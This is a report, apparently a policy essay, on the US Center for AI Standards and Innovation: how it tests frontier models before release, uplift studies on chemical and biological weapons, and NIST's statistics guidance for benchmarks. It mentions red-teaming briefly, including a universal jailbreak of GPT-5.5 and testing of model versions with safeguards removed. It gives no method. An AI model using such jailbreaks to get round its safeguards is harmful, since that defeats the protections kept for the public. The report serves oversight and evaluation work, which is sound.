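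Carvao later argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The texts support his view of the purpose, though the testing methods stayed much the same. The difference would matter most if a test found a problem with an American company's model. The old institute existed to find such problems, and NSM-25 required it to report them to the developer and summarize them for the president. The center can still tell the developer, but it must also promote American AI and defend it against foreign regulators, who would want to know the result. The institute had some of this conflict too, because the Commerce Department has always promoted American business, but Lutnick's list made that promotion part of the center's own job.

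### The unfinished misuse guidance

The institute's guidance for developers of "dual-use foundation models" shows the change more clearly than the mandates do. Executive Order 14110, which assigned the guidance, used that term for large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and the second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office.

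The guidance sets out voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing the risk that people will use a model to do serious harm. In response to comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft, the institute added appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It also put more weight on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. Marginal risk matters a good deal for open-weight models, and the institute revised the draft so that their developers could apply the guidance in proportion to the risk.

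The guidance was voluntary, but it would have had some force because Biden's order required companies to report their results on red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, once NIST had written it. The institute would therefore have influenced what the largest developers measured and told the government. Trump ended that connection when he rescinded the order, five days after the second draft appeared.

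The public could comment on the draft until 15 March 2025. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and its page for the draft, last updated in February 2025, still lists the comment period as open.

NIST seems to have given no reason. The subject matter probably wasn't the cause, since Lutnick kept chemical, biological and cyber risks in scope and the draft left out the bias questions that the new administration disliked. Disruption is a more likely explanation. In February 2025 the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and Axios reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the office was so new. The institute avoided the worst of the cuts, but it spent that spring waiting for a new name and new instructions.

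In November 2026 NIST asked for comments on a different draft from the center, about measuring uplift, which is close to what the institute had called marginal risk. The institute's draft had also covered what a developer should do when the measured risk is too high.

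## Testing American models before release

The Action Plan has the center evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers. In practice, the center signs an agreement with a company, which gives it access to unreleased models. The outline of this process comes mainly from an announcement NIST made on 5 May 2026, and the details come from what developers choose to publish about the tests.

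### The agreement

Companies sign agreements with the center voluntarily. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson referred to its arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as MOUs, or memorandums of understanding. Such a memorandum records what each side intends to do and usually can't be enforced in court.

The government has not published the texts of the agreements. According to NIST, they let the center evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. They also cover information-sharing and allow testing in classified settings, and NIST wrote that they are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. NIST did not mention any requirement that companies submit every model or delay a release until testing is finished.

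### How a test runs

The best-documented recent case is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI described the center's cyber and biology tests in the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. For each subject, the center received two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development. One was representative of the version OpenAI was about to launch, and OpenAI had set up the other to refuse fewer requests.

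The government needs the second copy, with its safeguards reduced or removed, to learn the worst that a determined criminal could get out of a model. Refusals hide what a model can do, and people can get past them. Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, the center's counterpart, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. NIST reported that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so presumably they don't always.

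A model may still refuse test tasks after the filters around it are switched off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested GPT-5.5, did so with the biological-risk filters disabled, but the model refused one set of tasks so often that SecureBio could conclude little from them. Whoever runs the system can turn off the filters, but refusals mostly come from the model's training, so removing them requires a different version of the model. If the model is closed, only the developer can supply that version, so this part of the test depends most on the company's goodwill.

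The center ran automated and human-led cyber tests on GPT-5.5. The automated tests were a benchmark on finding vulnerabilities and "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Human specialists also tested the model's ability to find flaws, exploit them and choose targets. They used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when the model refused a request. This was efficient, but their results reflect a mix of the two versions rather than either one alone.

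For biology, the center and other government bodies examined whether the models could give technical help to experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. Evaluators from across the government can take part in the center's tests. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from different agencies that the center convenes.

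Some of these tests require classified information, such as the correct answers needed to judge a model's advice on a nuclear weapon. Testers cannot send questions that draw on this information to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on a classified system. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the center would test the companies' models in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing.

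Moving a model onto government computers creates a new risk, because a thief could then steal its weights from the government instead of from the company. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a dedicated facility with no connection to outside networks. The facility need not be large. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced graphics processors, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Some evaluations require the center to host a model's internals, which the memo argues it could not do at an acceptable risk without sufficiently secure computers.

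After the tests, the company learns the results and decides how to respond. NIST hopes this will lead to "voluntary product improvements". The clearest public example involves Britain's AI Security Institute. After the institute found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI then provided had a configuration problem. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI credits the center with testing the model's capabilities but not its safeguards, which the British institute tested.

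Testing after release is also useful because customers may get a slightly different model from the one the testers saw. This happened with GPT-5.5, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released version. Developers also turn models into new products. According to CyberScoop, the American and British institutes first studied ChatGPT's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Their work with OpenAI later grew to include attacks on its AI agents, and the American institute found two new vulnerabilities.

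### From two companies to five

For twenty months after August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with announced agreements. The government published neither the original terms nor the renegotiated ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testing changed.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. The timing was probably due in large part to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. On 4 May, the day before the new agreements came out, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release. The prospect of compulsory reviews gave companies an obvious reason to agree to voluntary ones.

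Microsoft gave a different but compatible reason. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote that technology companies could not carry out tests tied to national security and public safety on their own. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* made the same case for a parallel agreement in Britain, under which officials contribute security expertise and the company contributes its experience of running AI at global scale.

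Chris Fall had only just become the center's director when he announced the agreements. He replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom the administration had pushed out after four days, according to Axios.

The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the Commerce Department's link led to an error message, and later to the center's general website. NIST's press release was also removed, although a NIST email bulletin with the opening paragraphs is still online. The deletion did not in itself cancel any agreement, but it removed the fullest official description of how the center tests American models, including the only official count of the tests.

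### What is public about individual tests

The center had completed "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list them or separate pre-release tests from later ones. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, the average is about two a month.

The public record is much thinner. It includes these cases:

| Model | Risk areas | Where results appeared |
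|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Biology, cyber, software development, safeguards | Joint report by the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Biology, cyber, software development | Joint report by the same two institutes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Biology | Anthropic's system card |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Biology, cyber | OpenAI's system card |
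| Unreleased models in NIST's count | Unknown | Nowhere |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card has a section on ASL-4 red teaming with the center. ASL-4 is the fourth of the company's AI Safety Levels, which are sets of precautions that get stricter as models become more dangerous. The section takes up less than a page in a document of more than 170 pages.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 is also short, but it includes findings. On biology, the center's testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in capabilities relevant to national security compared with a "helpful-only" GPT-5, a version that follows instructions without the usual refusals. This is only partly reassuring. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the comparison covers eight months of change, not the absolute level of danger, and without a "broad" increase the model could still have improved on particular tasks. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as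 having "High" biological and chemical capability, which triggers extra safeguards. SecureBio found that a late pre-release version scored above every human expert on its knowledge tests.

GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on the center's automated cyber tests, and the center's specialists saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from a few months earlier. OpenAI gives no scores from the center, but it does give scores from the British institute, which tested the same model. On expert-level tasks with five attempts allowed, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 90.5%, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

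Those British results sound more alarming than "marginal", but the two institutes may not disagree. Specialists trying out a model can easily form a different impression from the one automated scores give, and the institutes compared the model with different predecessors. Readers can't tell whether the findings conflict without the center's figures.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 contains even less about the center. The parts on biological and cyber capabilities list SecureBio, the security company Irregular and the British institute as outside testers, but not the center, though it may have tested the model anyway. Between the releases of the two cards, Hsiao (2026), citing unnamed sources, wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading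 models can do. The instruction as described covered the center's publications, not OpenAI's, so it may have nothing to do with the omission.

If the administration did give the instruction, it does not seem to have applied to Chinese models. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both released after the reported halt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But Congress did start asking in August why the reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. As a result, the center's reports on Chinese models, which use American ones for comparison, are now among the few places where it publishes scores for American models.

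### Whether testing needs secrecy

The center has little formal power. A company can decline to take part, and Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not among the five companies in the May 2026 announcement. If a model does badly in a test, the center can warn the company and other agencies, but it cannot delay the release.

Other parts of the government have stronger tools than the center. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an emergency export-control directive in 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using those two models. Anthropic complied by shutting them down for all users worldwide. The 2026 orders also created a 30-day access window for some models, separate from the center's agreements.

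Supporters of the voluntary approach think the center's lack of power is an advantage. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the center in a statement to Nextgov/FCW as the right place in government to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis around responsible practices". The case for this view is fairly strong. A developer that hands over an unreleased model without its safeguards is sharing its most dangerous and commercially sensitive asset. If the testers could block the release, or publish an embarrassing result just before it, the company would have good reason to hand over only what the law required, perhaps just the finished product with all its safeguards on. Publishing results can also be dangerous, since a detailed report on which steps of making a bioweapon a model explains well would help someone trying to make one choose which model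 to use.

The center's more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, are decent evidence that its approach gets it access, but not that secrecy is the reason. The British institute also has no power to demand models, and OpenAI published that institute's jailbreak and scores in April 2026. Three months later, OpenAI gave the institute early access to GPT-5.6 and published the new scores too. OpenAI controlled the wording both times, which may be what makes companies comfortable with disclosure.

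Critics say that outsiders can't check any of this. In comments that Cybersecurity Dive reported, Devin Lynch, a former official at the White House's cyber office, wrote, "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." A threat model is a set of assumptions about who would attack and how. Lynch wanted the center to publish what it is testing for and name its partners. The GPT-5.5 biology test supports his point. It measured help for experts, so its mild result doesn't show whether the model would help a beginner. A reader who knew only that the government had tested for biological risk would not realize this. Publishing such assumptions would reveal far less than publishing the answers.

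Critics also object that companies report on their own models. Because the British institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, likewise found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's system card. Government testing should help, but it helps less when the public sees the findings only as two or three sentences in the developer's own document.

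Freedom-of-information law has not made much about the testing public so far. In November 2026 the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The nonprofit had sued, and the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

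The Associated Press story on ABC News compares AI testing unfavorably with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison is good for models already on sale. The center could test those through the same paid access as any other customer, without receiving anything confidential, and publish the scores much as it does for Chinese models. That would not cover versions without safeguards, for which some secrecy is easier to defend. Even for those versions, the center could publish that it had tested a model, along with the date, the version and a one-paragraph finding, since OpenAI has already published most of that for GPT-5.5.

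The case for at least that much disclosure became stronger in the autumn of 2026, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics worry that officials could now alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. If someone softened a finding about an American model, there would usually be no published version to compare it with.

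## Measuring how far AI helps with chemical or biological weapons

The center's comparison of GPT-5.5 with an older GPT-5 showed how the two models differed. A government worried about weapons also needs to know a model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what people could do without it, and that is harder to measure. The center has released two relevant products: a chemistry benchmark built with Scale AI, in October 2026, and a draft guide to uplift studies, a month later.

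### Uplift and its arithmetic

Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Suppose researchers recruit 150 novices, split them at random into two groups of 75 and give everyone the same difficult laboratory task. Only the first group may use an AI model. If 15% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the measured uplift is 5 percentage points.

Random assignment means that the groups differ only by chance, apart from the model. But chance can do a lot with 75 people. The usual way to estimate how much is to multiply each group's success rate by its failure rate, divide by the number of people, add the two results and take the square root:

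√(0.15 × 0.85 / 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 75) ≈ 0.054

The standard error is 5.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured uplift, here from roughly −5.6 to +15.6 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift.

At the lower end, the model made people slightly worse at the task. At the upper end, it raised their success rate from 10% to about 26%. One official could therefore cite this study as evidence that the model is harmless, and another as grounds for alarm, without misreading the results.

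Recruiting more people narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many participants. With the same success rates, researchers would need about 335 people in each group before the interval excluded zero.

A difference in percentage points can also make a large relative increase in a rare event look small. If a model raised the share of would-be attackers who succeed from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the uplift would be only 0.2 percentage points, but successful attacks would triple. Researchers therefore often report the ratio of the two success rates as well.

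### DualChem, the chemistry benchmark

Scale AI built DualChem under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside body. The agreement dates from February 2025, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and the first benchmark appeared twenty months later. According to FedScoop, Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

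Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 ambiguous questions on topics such as how to design a molecule or carry out a synthesis. Scale's Madhu Sehwag gave the example of a question about making a protein.

The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models answered most of the questions they had flagged as dual-use, and their ratings of how serious the risk was often differed from experts' ratings.

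Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn "how much uplift that a novice can get" from a language model. The published scores don't measure this because the models answered the questions alone, with no novices involved and no comparison group working without AI. Estimating uplift from the 67% score would require knowing at least how well novices with a search engine do on the same questions, and whether correct answers lead to success in the lab. In a list of open questions about measuring AI, NIST noted that many evaluations lack relevant human baselines.

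A question benchmark is still useful for screening. Scale could put the same 600 questions to 30 models and compare the results directly, which would be impractical in a laboratory study. A low score is also informative, because a model that can't answer basic chemistry questions is unlikely to help anyone much. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark from the company onepot AI, describes a strong score on its general chemistry questions as probably necessary but not sufficient for real decisions in the laboratory. It found a clear gap between how models performed on those questions and how they performed on laboratory decisions.

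High scores are harder to interpret, partly because of what the questions ask. *SciHazard* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing whether a model can recall facts, when the danger depends on whether somebody could act on the answers. It also argues that automated graders lack the expertise to judge specialist answers, and that this leaves a large gap between the scores and the real risk. The paper is promoting a competing benchmark, but its first criticism is hard to dispute. DualChem's realistic questions partly address that criticism.

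Benchmark scores also don't rise in proportion to usefulness. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model has a 67% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, it has about a 2% chance of getting all ten right. A model that is right 95% of the time on each step would have about a 60% chance. Real users can notice mistakes and try again, so these figures are only illustrative, but a model whose benchmark score rises from 67% to 95% may become far more than 1.5 times as useful.

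Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND. This method from educational testing uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. The study found that many tasks in the biology benchmarks no longer provide any information about what new models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in a smaller set of difficult tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. An average over a whole benchmark would therefore tend to understate recent progress. The best models score 67% on DualChem, so it can still distinguish between models, though perhaps not for long.

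Scale's Max Fenkell said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, and he hopes DualChem will be a "blueprint". He sensibly left the analysis and the policy decisions to the government, which will need other evidence to make those decisions.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift in biology comes from a laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers used NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public stream of random numbers, to assign 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic,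 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with a model that cuts a novice's chances to about a quarter and with one that more than doubles them.

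The investigators had expected something quite different, as had the subject experts and the superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) whom a companion study surveyed:

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points |
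| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Under the planning assumptions, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect. But the tasks were much harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested, and only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few to compare the groups. The investigators later calculated that, at the internet group's success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

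Other measurements suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing and maintaining cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. The models seem to have helped people start and make more progress, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks.

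The investigators then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result should be treated with caution, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. They concluded from the upper figure that effects larger than about 2.6-fold are unlikely. That is reassuring compared with the more dramatic forecasts, but a policymaker might not consider a 2.6-fold increase in successful attempts modest.

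Models that beat experts on biology benchmarks did little for beginners. Hong and colleagues think this is because experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. On the task that depended most on precise technical details, the models frequently got those details wrong, and the AI group asked for the correct materials about as often as the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in the models' usefulness, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

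The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But the people who used AI most did no better at the cell task than the others, which is weak evidence that more practice would not have changed the result.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked four hours a day and had to promise not to study at home, restrictions that wouldn't apply to a determined attacker. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

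### The draft guidance on uplift studies

The center's second product is NIST Special Publication 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST released the initial public draft on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The title covers more than weapons, and the same arithmetic applies to a study of whether AI makes office workers more productive. Earlier in 2026 the center issued a separate draft on automated benchmarks, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced, so it now has drafts on tests with and without human participants.

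Researchers who run uplift studies have had few shared rules to follow. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners for RAND and found methodological problems at every stage, from design to interpretation. (RCTs are randomized controlled trials.) Emerging remedies include standard libraries of tasks, which would make studies easier to compare, and systems that record exactly which version of a model and its tools participants used. Hong is a co-author of that report. The trial in Boston shows how much depends on decisions that guidance on uplift has to address.

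Researchers have to decide whom to recruit and how much to train them in using AI. The Boston trial used novices, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields, whereas the center's biology tests of GPT-5.5 looked at help for experts. The Boston volunteers got four hours of training, which is probably more than most people have had. For weapons, though, what matters is how much help a persistent person could get from a model, so a study that trains its volunteers thoroughly would be more informative.

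The comparison group is just as difficult to choose, because "without the model" can mean several things. Hong and colleagues gave the comparison group internet access but had to block AI tools on both the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Even so, four of the 76 reported using AI occasionally. This design measures what AI adds to internet access without AI tools. To decide whether one more model is dangerous, a government should give the comparison group the AI models that anyone can already use. If those models already provide most of the help, a new one could show almost no uplift while the total danger from AI remained high. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators specify who the attacker is, what tools that person already has, and which obstacle the model removes.

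Researchers cannot ethically have volunteers work on a real weapon, so every study uses a harmless stand-in, and its results depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the real task. The tasks also need to be of the right difficulty. In the Boston study, two of the core tasks were so hard that few people in either group finished them, while more than half of the internet group completed the cell task, which the planners had expected to be difficult. Larger pilot studies would help, as would recording how far each participant got, because a count of successes loses most of the information when almost everyone fails.

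Good reporting mostly means committing to the method before seeing the results. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They also disclosed that they had lowered the passing mark for one task after the sessions ended, but before they knew the groups. Readers who discovered an undisclosed change like that would have good reason to distrust the study. Studies should also report the uncertainty around their results, and NIST has complained that some presentations of benchmark scores leave out even basic error bars. In biology, a detailed report could also help an attacker, so the Boston team had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts assess that risk before publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, each had a seat on the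 board, but neither had authority over the design.

Cost may limit the guidance more than any of this. The Boston volunteers spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. A trial of the same length with 335 people in each group, enough to distinguish the 5-point uplift in the earlier example from zero, would take about 100,000 hours, which is a lot for an office with a budget of around $15 million a year.

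Such trials are also slow. The trial's sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. The eight weeks of laboratory work alone exceed the 30-day access window that the 2026 orders created for some models, so a trial like this can't inform the decision to release the model it tests. It could help evaluators calibrate faster tests. If benchmark scores reliably predicted uplift in a series of trials, the center could estimate a new model's uplift from its score within days. The Boston result suggests that the scores predict uplift only weakly, at least for novices, and it will take several more trials to find out how weakly.

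## Guidance and partnerships for other evaluators

Most testing of AI models happens outside the center. Developers test their own products, companies and federal agencies try out models before buying them, and universities and nonprofits run their own tests. The Action Plan lists five actions under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" that are meant to help these groups test well, and only two name the center.

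| Action under the heading | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems | NIST, including the center |
| Develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI models | NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies |
| Hold meetings on building evaluations at least twice a year | The center |
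| Build testbeds for trying out AI systems in realistic settings | The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation |
| Convene the NIST AI Consortium | The Commerce Department |

In practice the center has written much of the measurement science as well, while other parts of NIST run testing programs that outsiders could easily mistake for the center's. NIST's 2026 documents on evaluation are a good example, since their numbers look alike and some are only drafts:

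| Document | Subject | Who wrote it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | The center | Draft of 30 January |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark scores | The center and the Information Technology Laboratory | Report of 19 February |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | The center, with one author from the laboratory | Report of March |
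| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation for a particular organization | NIST, apparently not the center | Draft of 7 August |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | The center | Draft of 24 November |

None of them binds anyone.

### Running a benchmark

NIST AI 800-2 is the closest thing the center has to a manual. It covers automated benchmarks, in which a computer asks a model questions and scores the answers. NIST aimed it at the technical staff who run these tests for developers, independent evaluators and organizations that use AI. The center also wanted comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists.

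The draft's three parts follow the order of the work. A state housing agency that wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions, for example, first has to decide what it wants to find out and choose a benchmark to match. A model's score on university physics questions won't help much. Then the agency has to run the test. Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores without either making a mistake, because the score can depend on small choices such as how many attempts the model gets and whether it may search the web. Finally, the agency has to analyze the results and report them so that readers can tell how far to trust them.

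The draft also applies to AI agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because the result depends on the tools and computer environment the tester provides. In July 2026, six months after the draft's release, an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), published a guide for evaluators that mostly leaves agents aside. For fuller advice on agents' reliability, the design of the software around a model, and setting up a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system for testing), the guide refers readers to the draft, NIST AI 800-2, among other documents.

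The center took comments until 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. The center had no plans to publish the comments, but some of the groups that wrote them did. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who study AI agents, argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that the draft neglects reliability. One agent might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, while another completes any given task 70% of the time. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

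Civil-rights groups asked the center to add testing for discrimination. Their letter, National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), also praised the center's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. The request is unlikely to succeed, since Lutnick's list of functions left discrimination out. But it has some basis in the Action Plan, which calls for agencies to evaluate AI systems partly "for compliance with existing law", and existing law forbids discrimination in housing. The hypothetical housing agency would need some way to check that its chatbot doesn't steer families with children away from certain buildings.

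NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every purpose, and recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money. The center promised voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, and its November draft on uplift is one of these.

### How much a score can vary

In December 2025 the center listed a technical report on uncertainty among its projects. NIST published it two months later as *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Its main idea is that a benchmark score can be used to estimate either *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, or *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the whole class of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without making clear which they mean.

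Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 70%. If the 500 questions stand for a wider class, luck enters through the choice of questions, because another 500 might have suited the model better or worse. The standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 66% to 74%.

If only those 500 questions matter, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose the model always gets 300 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the last 100 right half the time. Only the last 100 add uncertainty. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5 questions, or 1%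 of 500. The 95% interval is then about 68% to 72%.

The evaluator can't work out the narrower interval from a single run, however. A single correct answer looks the same whether the model always gets that question right or got lucky. Asking each question several times solves this problem, and in the example it also changes the two intervals by very different amounts:

| Attempts at each question | Interval if only these 500 questions matter | Interval if they stand for a wider class |
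|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% to 72.0% | 66.0% to 74.0% |
| 10 | 69.4% to 70.6% | 66.4% to 73.6% |

Ten attempts at each question measure the model's performance on these questions almost exactly but barely improve the estimate for the wider class of questions. To improve that estimate, the evaluator needs more questions. With 2,000 questions and one attempt at each, the interval for the wider class would shrink to about 68% to 72%.

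Whether evaluators measure accuracy on a benchmark's own questions or on the wider class of questions it represents can change which model looks best. The center and the laboratory analyzed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class, which is usually what buyers care about. So a developer could correctly advertise a lead over a rival that gives customers little reason to choose its model.

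NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In simplified form, it assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

and estimates both from the models' answers, much like the item response theory that RAND applied to biology benchmarks. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. In NIST's tests this method gave similar scores for generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, at the price of more assumptions about the data.

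It also estimates how hard each question is, which can expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or some of the labels were wrong.

The method can also separate the kinds of unreliability that worried the Princeton researchers. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one on reading small tables about penguins and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, they tended to give consistent results for each question, and some questions were much harder than others. On the logic questions, the results varied more from one attempt to the next. In the extreme case where a model has an independent 83% chance of being right on every attempt, asking three times and taking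 the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 92%, but asking again doesn't help with a question the model always gets wrong.

All this assumes that the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of the wider class, which statistics can't establish. They rarely do, because benchmark writers choose questions that they can score easily or that current models fail. The interval of 66% to 74% doesn't account for that. NIST offers the modest, sensible advice that evaluators should decide which kind of accuracy they want to measure, choose a method to match, and disclose their assumptions.

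### Scoring well without doing the task

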